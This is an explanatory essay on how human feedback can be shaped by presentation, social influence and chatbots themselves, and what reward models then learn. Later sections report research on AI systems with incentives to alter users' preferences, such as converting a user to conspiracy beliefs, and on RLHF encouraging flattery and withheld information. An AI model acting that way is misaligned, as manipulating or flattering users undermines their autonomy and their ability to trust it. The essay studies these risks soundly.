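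The researchers invited people to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled so that people would not recognise the pairs.

On these repeated pairs, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. The 20% figure reflects more inconsistency than it seems to, because Keswani and colleagues counted departures from whichever answer a person gave more often. Someone tossing a coin would depart from that answer only about 34% of the time over six showings and 38% over ten.

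They also examined whether people's decision rules changed. For each person and session, they fitted a statistical model to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact about the patients. They then checked how often the models from two sessions would choose the same patient in 10,000 random pairs. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less often, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time. Sixty choices give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so two models would often disagree even if a person's rule never changed. But this error should not grow with the number of days between sessions, so some of the change is probably real, though small on average.

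The steadiest participants came to rely more heavily on the one fact they already considered most important. The least steady kept using many facts and changed the weights they gave them. Keswani and colleagues report that the measured shift in this second group rose strongly over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it could never have fallen, and the comparison between groups is therefore more informative than the rise.

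The drift made people's choices harder to predict. Models trained to predict individuals' choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest, depending on the type of model. For the least steady group, predictions also tended to get worse as the number of choices between the training data and the predicted choice grew.

Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that reflect moral learning and ignore those that come from tiredness or distraction. Their data often can't be used to tell the two apart. Suppose a participant at first weighs all eight facts but later looks mainly at how many years of life a transplant would add. She may have concluded that life years matter most, or she may have got tired and found a shortcut. Her choices would be the same either way, but the best guide to what she wants would be her last session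 if she had changed her mind and her first if she was tired.

Other evidence doesn't settle the question. People who took longer to answer were slightly less stable in their choices, even after adjusting for how difficult they found the pair. This is hard to explain by carelessness alone. Participants who completed every session rated, at the end, how much each fact had influenced them. Those with the most stable choices credited more facts than their choices seemed to reflect, so asking people for their reasons may not reveal the rule they actually used. Comparing repeated answers to the same pair within a session with answers given days apart might help separate momentary noise from slower change, but the study's stability score combines both kinds of repetition.

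Even a change that reflected genuine learning might have nothing to do with the questioning. Every participant answered 60 comparisons in each session, so the study had no control group. People may have read about transplants, talked to their families or been in a different mood. To isolate the effect of giving feedback, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to answer only at the beginning and the end. If those people's preferences drifted as far as everyone else's, the sessions in between would not be the cause. The study does show that moral preferences can drift while people give feedback, which matters to engineers who pool labels from different days, whatever the cause.

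### People who write with an opinionated assistant

A person giving judgements may also see an AI system's judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed, compared with 0.3% where it agreed. They were judging something they could see and could reasonably treat the algorithm's answer as evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that an algorithm would change someone's view of a political or moral question.

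In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

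Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue for the side its text supported. This alone could mean they accepted convenient text they didn't believe, but their answers to a survey afterwards also differed. In the survey, 45% of people whose assistant wrote favourably about social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction.

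Most people didn't notice the slant. Even among those whose view the assistant opposed, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, because participants might then have felt bound by them. Instead, they asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand, and found that the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by about 0.14 standard deviations. Some participants may therefore have changed their minds without realising it, as happened when people accepted altered answers in the Swedish experiments.

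The experiment tested a strong slant on a topic chosen because few people have entrenched views about it, and it measured opinions only once, in the same session. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others that address some of these limits.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who used an assistant whose suggestions favoured testing ended up almost half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without one. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, the shift would be roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Self-perception is again a plausible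 part of it, since people may infer their opinion from what they find themselves writing. But opinions also shifted among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions, perhaps because the suggestions changed which considerations they had in mind as they wrote.

The second experiment involved 1,097 people and harder topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, fracking and genetically modified organisms. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side among people who wrote with it, but not among those who wrote without it. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. These results are good evidence that using the assistant caused the change, but the researchers did not test whether it lasted.

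It is less clear that people's *values* changed. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the assistant completing a sentence with the claim that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who accepts that claim could turn against the death penalty while caring about the same things as before. Similarly, a user who reads that professional carers are scarce might come to prefer reply A without changing their view of what children owe their parents. The weaker effect of the list suggests that factual learning wasn't the only cause, but a rating from one to five can't show whether people's values changed.

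The assistant can also affect people who never use it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were AI-assisted. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated, more competent and more positive when they had used AI. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them. In a further test with 8,798 readers, AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted more. So a user's decision to accept a paragraph is poor evidence that it expresses her view, and the paragraph may change other people's minds.

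### How long does a chatbot's influence last?

A few researchers have checked whether chatbots change people's views for long. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo use evidence to try to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published much larger experiments on political issues in the UK, with nearly 77,000 participants. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the immediate change in their attitudes remained.

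A correction to a factual belief may last because the person has learned something, whereas a shift in her view of a contested policy can be weakened by everything else she hears. The question about the parent is more like the policy question. But in both sets of experiments, the researchers had told the model to persuade. A chatbot that merely stresses duty whenever someone asks about a sick parent would probably have a weaker effect in any one conversation.

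Small effects could still add up across a population, because many people use the same few models. Suppose 75% of people favour reply A, and training on their labels produces a chatbot that nearly always gives it. If using the chatbot moved everyone's view by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the experiment on social media, support for A would rise to about 81%. If 40% of that shift remained after a month, support would fall to between 77% and 78%. These figures assume a single exposure. When someone returns to the chatbot every week, the effect has less time to fade between uses. Dolan notes that nobody yet knows whether repeated use of a biased writing assistant compounds the effect.

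## When does the shaping of preferences change what a model learns?

Depending on how the feedback process influences raters, a reward model may still rank two replies correctly. Suppose 75% of raters would choose reply A (duty to family) over reply B (personal plans) if the process had not influenced them. The Bradley-Terry model should learn a score gap of 1.10 in A's favour.

### Random clicking

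If 40% of the labels come from people who have no view and in effect toss a coin, the recorded share for A is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65%. The gap in scores falls to 0.62, but A still has the higher score. Random labels pull the share towards 50% but never past it, so with enough labels the order stays the same unless every label is random.

Experiments on reward models fit this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found, as *Aligning to Illusions* did, that random errors changed the models' confidence before they affected accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a model on RewardBench, a standard benchmark on which guessing scores about 0.5. The model scored 0.804 when a quarter of its training labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532 when all were.

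The smaller gap makes little difference to a chatbot choosing only between A and B. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, training would favour A by about 490 to one instead of 59,000 to one, and users would see A almost every time either way.

Random clicking can reverse a reward model's ranking of two replies if they differ in more than one way and the clicking affects some values more than others. Suppose raters prefer duty to personal plans by 1.10 and also value clear writing, which the reward model has learned from other comparisons to score at 0.80. A clumsy reply about duty should then score 1.10 − 0.80 = 0.30 higher than a clear reply about personal plans. If raters toss coins on 40% of family questions but never on clarity, the reward model learns a preference for duty of only 0.62. The difference becomes 0.62 − 0.80 = −0.18, so the clear reply ranks first. Raters seem most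 likely to click at random on unfamiliar moral questions, in which case the reward model would give their moral views too little weight relative to qualities they find easy to judge.

### A presentation that favours one reply

Now suppose every rater first reads about a carer who collapsed from exhaustion, and that this lowers the log-odds of choosing A (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 1.5, from 1.10 to −0.40. Raters then choose A 40% of the time, and the reward model ranks B first.

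More labels would only make an engineer more confident in the wrong answer, just as they would if labellers were biased towards the reply on the left.

The last stage of training then magnifies the error. A gap of −0.40 with the same penalty weight makes the chatbot favour B by about 55 to one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mechanism when raters favour agreement with the user. If the starting model's replies that agree with the user score higher on average than its other replies, optimisation makes agreement more common. They derive a penalty on agreement that cancels the increase, but an engineer can apply it only after identifying which way the labels are biased.

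A shift of 1.5 is large compared with the effects of ordinary design choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters preferred the second reply on 41.6% of tasks and the first on 36.5%, with no overall preference on the rest. That is a shift of about 0.13, and even this may not be due to position, since stronger models may have written more of the second replies.

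Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *Annotation Sensitivity* by randomly assigning 917 people to five layouts of the same task, which was to mark hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. Raters who answered both questions on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, while those who went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language marked 33.5%. The difference is about 0.3 in log-odds. A shift of that size would reverse a majority preference held by fewer than about 57% of raters, but not one held by 75%. Models trained on labels from different layouts also gave different predictions for some of the same tweets.

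Changes of wording may have larger effects. When Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate how harmful two pairs of equivalent requests were, the average scores within a pair differed by 17.7 points out of 100, though only one of the two differences was statistically significant. Language models that replace human raters need similar checks. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a model repeats its labels under one task design and whether those labels stay the same when the design changes.

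Engineers can often correct the distortion by varying the presentation. Suppose half the raters, chosen at random, read about the exhausted carer, and the other half read about a lonely widower, which shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards A. The share choosing A is 40% in the first half and 93% in the second, or 67% overall, which gives a gap of 0.69. The order is right again, but the gap is still too small. An engineer who recorded which story each rater read can recover the original gap of 1.10 by averaging the gaps within the two halves, −0.40 and 2.60.

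*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a related result about the position of replies. Suppose raters make mistakes in 10% of cases where the better reply is on the left and 30% where it is on the right. If the better reply appears equally often on each side, the result implies that training proceeds as if the error rate were 20% everywhere. Randomising the order therefore makes the position bias affect training as if raters chose at random in 40% of cases and got half of those wrong.

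Swapping left and right exactly cancels the effect of position. Stories are harder to balance, because nobody can be sure that the widower's story shifts people as much as the carer's does. If the widower's story shifted them by only 0.5, the average gap would be 0.60.

### Pooling labels from different conditions

If an engineer doesn't record the story, it becomes hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this term for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Its examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and the objective the rater was applying. The wording of the question, the previous task and any discussion beforehand also fit the definition.

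A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided the data cover all pairs evenly. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other replies.

Suppose raters also see a third reply, C, which declines to give any advice. In 60% of tasks, they have just read the story about the widower, and they rank A first, B second and C last. In the other 40%, they have just read the story about the carer, and they rank B first, C second and A last. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its count is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 70%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although most raters who compare A with B choose A.

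If 80% of tasks had followed the widower story, A's count would have been 80% and B's 60%, and A would have come first. The raters would react to each story as before, so whoever schedules the tasks decides which reply wins. Dropping C from the dataset would also put A first under the original schedule.

Pooling does less harm when the context only adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the replies are then ranked by their average value to raters. But they prove that no method can always recover average value from pooled comparisons, because a choice doesn't show how much it matters to the rater. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that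 a minority badly needs.

One study used a public dataset to test the effect of hidden context. Raters had judged half of the comparisons in the dataset by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Reward models trained on these labels were then given pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful text. The model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The criterion given to raters had a large effect on what the reward model learned, and the model trained on both sets of labels had no information about which criterion lay behind each one.

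Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the labels. In one version, the content of the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels and 77% with the harmlessness labels, but only 53% with both together. An engineer can use a figure like this to detect that a context is missing, but not to identify it. The cause could be the instructions, the interface or a real difference in values between raters.

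In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found such differences across seven widely used datasets. They used a neural network to describe the difference between two replies by a few recognisable features, such as "uses emojis", and estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length. Joking instead of giving serious advice made a reply more likely to be preferred among Reddit users but less likely in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Refusing a request cut a reply's chance by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, while going along with a violent or illegal request cut it by 14 points in HH-RLHF.

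The conditions of feedback may not have created these tastes, because the datasets also differ in who the raters were and what they asked about. People who enjoy jokes may be more likely to spend time on Reddit, and visitors who want a chatbot without restrictions may be drawn to LMArena. Nobody assigned raters to datasets at random, and Movva and colleagues note that their features may not have caused people's choices. The layout experiment by Kern and colleagues avoids this problem, and its effects were much smaller.

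Movva and colleagues show that the people collecting feedback can limit what it reveals through the replies they offer raters. Raters for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to hold conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from many models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four replies with diverse values, and these differed more in substance. If raters never see a reply that favors duty alongside one that favors personal plans, their labels can't reveal which of the two they prefer.

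A label's meaning also depends on which two replies the rater compared. In the Community Alignment dataset, replies that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen, though three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the conversation. A reward model could learn to penalise emphasis on sustainability even in conversations where it is relevant.

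Engineers sometimes remove disagreement from feedback data. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for most pairs of replies and kept the three most similar. They then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those labels were far apart, and the 22% on which they averaged out to no preference. A standard measure of agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88. This was a good way to clean the data if the raters had disagreed through carelessness, but if they had disagreed because they had different experiences of family life, it removed the comparisons that divide people and made the remaining labels look more settled than people's views are.

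### Raters who influence one another

Discussion among labellers can make their labels less informative even if it favours neither reply. Suppose an engineer collects 1,000 labels from 100 groups of ten, and discussion within each group gives its members' labels a correlation of 0.5. The usual formula divides the number of labels by 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation, which here is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 labels therefore carry as much information as about 182 independent ones.

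If the groups are random samples of the public and discussion pushes some groups towards A and others towards B, the expected share for A can stay at 75%. Only the margin of error grows, from about 2.7 percentage points either way to about 6.3. That is still too small to put A's lead in doubt, but an engineer who ignored the grouping could mistake chance for a real preference if opinion were more evenly divided.

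Enlarging the groups hardly helps. With 100 members in each of the 100 groups, the engineer would have 10,000 labels but only as much information as about 198 independent labels would carry. Adding groups helps much more, since 1,000 groups of ten would carry as much information as about 1,820 independent labels.

A correlation of 0.5 is probably too high for most discussions. In the experiments on Deliberative Polls, a group's makeup had little effect on its members' final views. At a correlation of 0.05, the original 1,000 labels would be worth about 690 independent labels. Groups that have to agree on a common answer could come much closer to 0.5 or exceed it.

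The correction fails if there is only one group, such as OpenAI's contractors, who shared instructions and a chat room. Any influence they all shared, like the story about the exhausted carer, would have shifted the whole dataset, and comparing the contractors with one another could not reveal it.

### A chatbot that moves its raters

A deployed chatbot can change its users' preferences, and the company may then train the next version on those users' labels. Suppose each reply is scored by how strongly it stresses duty, and people who have never used the chatbot prefer a score of 2. Using the chatbot draws people towards what they read, so their preferred score becomes 2 plus half the chatbot's current score.

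The company starts with a chatbot at level 0 and repeatedly retrains it to match the users' ideal. The first labels put the ideal at 2. Once the chatbot is at 2, users want 3, and at 3 they want 3.5. The process settles at 4, where the users' ideal equals the chatbot's level (2 + 4/2 = 4). At that point the reward model predicts users' wishes perfectly and new labels give the company no reason to change the chatbot, although people without the chatbot wanted 2.

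The labels for A and B would change too. Suppose A is at level 3 and B at level 0, and a reply's score falls with the square of its distance from the rater's ideal. If 75% of raters choose A when their ideal is 2, then 99.6% choose it when their ideal is 4.

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1950s, when they asked whether a published forecast could come true despite influencing the events it described. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of this for machine learning. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that result from its own use, as the chatbot at level 4 does.

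They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can move when the model moves by one unit. γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes when the model or the data change. For the squared error in this example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The users' ideal moves by half a unit for each unit the chatbot moves, so ε is 0.5, and each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to 4.

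If users' ideal moved a full unit for each unit of the chatbot's level, it would be 2 plus that level, and retraining would go 2, 4, 6 and so on without end. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which retraining never settles because people react against the model. If users wanted a strong emphasis on duty whenever the chatbot gave it little, and little whenever the chatbot gave it a lot, the company would keep alternating between the two.

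A stable model need not have the smallest possible error. Suppose 60% of residents favour A when the model predicts an even split, and each percentage point that the prediction rises above 50% adds a quarter of a point to A's support. The stable prediction is about 63.3%, because it produces that same level of support. But a prediction of 70% has a slightly lower average squared error across residents. Support reaches only 65%, but residents become more alike and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they are. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model helps to produce give no reason to change it. Stability and low error both measure how well the model predicts people after influencing them, so neither accounts for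 what people wanted beforehand.

The theory's guarantee that retraining converges may not apply to RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the chatbot that training produces, so the sensitivity condition generally fails. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that update as data arrive will reach stability no matter how people respond, though sometimes only as a mixture of models. This result widens the range of cases in which a company could end up at a point like 4.

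Even if people's preferences don't change, repeatedly training a model on comparisons between its own outputs can also make it oscillate or collapse towards an extreme, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that another form of repeated training rarely amplified a model's traits, but suggests that preference training plausibly could, partly because users' tastes may drift towards those traits.

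*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a system trains on the outputs its users pick as favourites, while the users' tastes drift towards its average output. If the system trains only on these picks, it can end up producing a single kind of output that users have come to prefer, and the kind depends on where the system and its users started. If enough of the training data comes from other sources, the outcome is the same wherever they started.

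They illustrated this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cat images came to dominate. When 90% of the data in each round came from outside, the mix of images stayed close to even in both cases.

Changing tastes probably contributed little to the takeover. The simulated users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the system's output in each round, and repeated selection can produce the same collapse when tastes are fixed. The theorem also doesn't cover the successful run. With choices as sharp as those in the experiment, its guarantee holds only if the users' picks make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, and they made up 10%. Wei and colleagues describe their limits as conservative, and the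 experiment suggests they are right, but it doesn't show precisely how much outside data a real system would need.

Outside data would help the chatbot that settled at 4. If labels from people who had never used it got half the weight in each retraining, the level would settle at about 2.7, and if they got 90%, at 2.1. The company would need to find enough of these people, which becomes harder as the chatbot spreads.

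### A process that is part of the want

All these calculations compare what the reward model learned with what people wanted before the influence, such as the 75% share for A or the level of 2. If the preference forms only through that influence, there is no earlier figure to compare with. Suppose labels put A at 50% a week before a town meeting, and 75% of residents leave the meeting wanting A as the town's common view. The earlier labels can't serve as a baseline for that common view because it didn't exist when they were collected.

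In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the difference between its average value and the true value. Here there is no true value apart from the meeting, so it makes no sense to say that the discussion added or removed a bias of 25 points. If the same people had held a different meeting and finished with 40% for A, neither result could be used to measure the error in the other. The residents could still compare how the meetings were run, for example whether the information was accurate and whether everyone had a chance to speak.

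A resident may still press the wrong button, and a reward model may still predict the town's view badly. Engineers can check for both mistakes by comparing the resident's choice and the model's prediction with the view the town reached at the meeting.

Kern and colleagues face a similar choice in interpreting the effects of their layouts. If each tweet has a correct label, they say, those effects are noise. If labels from different layouts are equally valid, the researchers changed what the raters were labelling when they chose the layout.

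A rater's choice can be an error even if she had no earlier preference. If she picks B because it is on the right, she is unlikely to defend that as a reason, so an engineer can correct for position without knowing what she would otherwise have wanted. But a resident who wants A because the town worked it out together might well give the discussion as her reason, and correcting for it would remove part of what she wants.

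An engineer's options therefore depend on whether the influence pushes everyone the same way, and on whether the labels can be compared with something the influence hasn't affected.

| Condition | What the reward model learns | What an engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters click at random equally often on every question** | The right order with too small a gap (0.62) | Ignore it if only the order matters |
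| **Raters click at random more often on some questions** | Possibly the wrong order for replies that differ in several ways | Correct it, using repeated labels to estimate the noise on each kind of question |
| **Every rater sees the same slanted presentation** | The wrong order (−0.40) if the slant is strong enough | Nothing with these labels alone |
| **Presentations with equal and opposite slants vary at random** | The right order (0.69), or the full gap (1.10) if the engineer records them | Correct it |
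| **Raters influence one another within many separate groups** | The right share on average, with a wider margin of error | Correct the margin and add more groups |
| **The chatbot changes its users' preferences** | What users want now (4), not what they wanted without it (2) | Correct it only with data from people it has not influenced, and only if their preferences are the right standard |
| **The process is part of the want** | The view the process produced | Compare procedures, since there is no earlier value from which the result could be an error |

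## Which preferences should a system serve if it can change them?

If using a chatbot moves people's preferred emphasis on family duty from 2 to 4, the company behind it must choose between serving what people would have wanted without the chatbot and what they want now. Collecting more labels cannot settle this choice, because whose labels should count depends on which option the company chooses.

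*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem through the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow, and even less clear if the assistant helped to change her mind. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about health because that works better than holding her to a diet. Alice would end up content with a change that would have appalled her at the start.

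### A reward that the system can alter

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations (states), a set of actions, a rule giving the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step and stays the same throughout the task. The system searches for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that collects the most reward.

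Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions, as before. Θ is the set of conditions the person's mind could be in. Each condition θ covers preferences, but also beliefs and moods, because existing methods for learning rewards can't separate these. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

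the chance that action a, taken in state s with the person in condition θ, leads to state s′ and condition θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can earn a high score from the person as she is and a low one from the person she might become. If no single policy is best by the lights of every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

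Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer, and if the system stops, he goes back to how he was. Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 before he is converted and at 100 afterward. In a version of the example that they describe as mathematically identical, the unconverted person scores being left alone at 10.

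One natural objective adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment. Over H steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories then earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

and a system that leaves him alone earns 10H. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system should leave him alone. With three they are 100 and 30, and converting him pays. This is an influence incentive: the objective rewards the system for changing the preferences by which it is judged.

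Adding the scores makes sense only if a point means the same to Bob before and after his conversion, and nothing in the method for learning rewards guarantees that. Someone could defend the objective by saying that −100 is too small a penalty, and that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should set one large enough to outweigh all the later gains. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two would keep raising their numbers to exceed each other's.

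Carroll and colleagues also give a case in which a system maximizes the total score by influencing a person, even though she prefers to be left alone both before and after it changes her. She gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced in her ordinary condition, and 25 and 20 respectively in her altered condition. Over three steps, the system gets 45 points by influencing her twice and then stopping, against 15 for never influencing her. The total is higher because the influence moves her into a condition in which she gives higher scores to everything.

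Judging a system by the preferences a person had at the start removes any gain from replacing them, but the system may still change them. An example is the case of Derek, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets round to it. His assistant could push him into it. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores each further step at −10. A system that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, and his preferences will change as a result of living the life he wanted.

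### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The person at each moment, judging that moment | It pays to convert Bob | Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement |
| **Final reward** | The person at the end, judging everything | It pays to convert Bob even if there is only one step | RLHF, if each word of a reply is a step |
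| **Initial reward** | The person at the start | It makes Derek a poet, and keeps Bob a believer if he began as one | Fitting a reward model once, then training on long conversations |
| **Natural shifts** | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that path, and still makes Derek a poet | Some research proposals for recommender systems |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | The person at each moment, provided their preferences develop as they would have without the system | It often permits only inaction | Nothing in use |
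| **Myopic reward** | The person now, judging the next step only | It chooses clickbait | RLHF, if each whole reply is a step, and most recommender systems |
| **Privileged reward** | One version of the person that someone has picked as the right one | Someone has to pick, and serving that version can still change the person | Methods that try to correct for people's biases |
| **Unambiguous desirability** | Every version the person could become | It often permits only inaction | Nothing in use |

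Ordinary RLHF appears twice because which objective it resembles depends on what counts as a step. A rater reads a whole reply before judging it, and her preferences may change as she reads. If the reply about duty is authoritative enough to persuade her that duty is what matters, she judges it by that new preference. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare RLHF to the final-reward objective and suggest that this may help explain why RLHF encourages flattery and the hiding of information. If a step is a whole reply, RLHF optimizes only one step ahead and is closer to the myopic objective.

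They describe these matches as rough. Among other things, the matches assume that one can tell from the training data which condition each rater was in. If that assumption fails, the reward model mixes the judgements of many people in many conditions, and training gives priority to a version of the person that corresponds to no actual person.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective gets every example right, because a second example has the same numbers as Bob's but seems to call for a different answer. Diana is slumped on the sofa, scrolling through bad news, and her AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and energetic Diana scores it at 100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. Any rule that uses only the scores and transitions must treat the two alike, so the model is missing whatever distinguishes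 them.

### Why changing the planning horizon doesn't help

An engineer might try to remove the incentive by limiting how far ahead the system plans. This works for Bob, since converting him brings no net gain within two steps. It also rules out any influence that takes longer to carry out than the system can plan for.

But some ways of influencing users bring the system an immediate reward. A misleading headline gets a click but later leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose the headline every time because it doesn't account for the later loss. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. However, a system that plans further ahead may also find strategies that a one-step planner could not, such as building a habit that users can't break.

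Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for long horizons about a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot go back after the change. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, then the best policy under real-time reward brings about the change whenever the horizon is long enough. Bob's example illustrates why, although he can go back. Converting him earns an average of 100 − 200/H per step, which approaches 100 as the horizon H grows because the initial loss occurs only once. Leaving him alone earns 10 per step at any horizon.

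It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A video site may choose one video at a time, always taking the one with the longest predicted viewing session. Those predictions come from sessions that the previous version of the system produced. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining of this kind converges on the policy that long-range planning would have chosen, even though each choice looks short-sighted. The same would apply to a chatbot trained one reply at a time to make users come back next week.

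### The cautious rule

The last objective in the table tries to permit influence only when nobody could object to it. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that policy π can expect from the person in condition θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This rule still allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying undecided is worst, so the system is allowed to encourage either.

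In harder cases, the rule leaves the system no permitted action. Unconverted Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory, which seems right, but tired Diana vetoes every nudge, which is less clearly right. The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person that only manipulation could produce. A chatbot might tell a worried daughter what a week of professional care costs, and almost every version of her would be glad to know. But if the same chatbot could, over several months, convince her that even considering outside help betrays her mother, that version of her can veto the information.

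Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative and suggest that, when it permits only inaction, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. For a chatbot, though, inaction is not obviously the safe choice. Someone who asks whether to move home to care for a parent and gets no answer still has to decide, and whoever else is talking to them will influence that decision.

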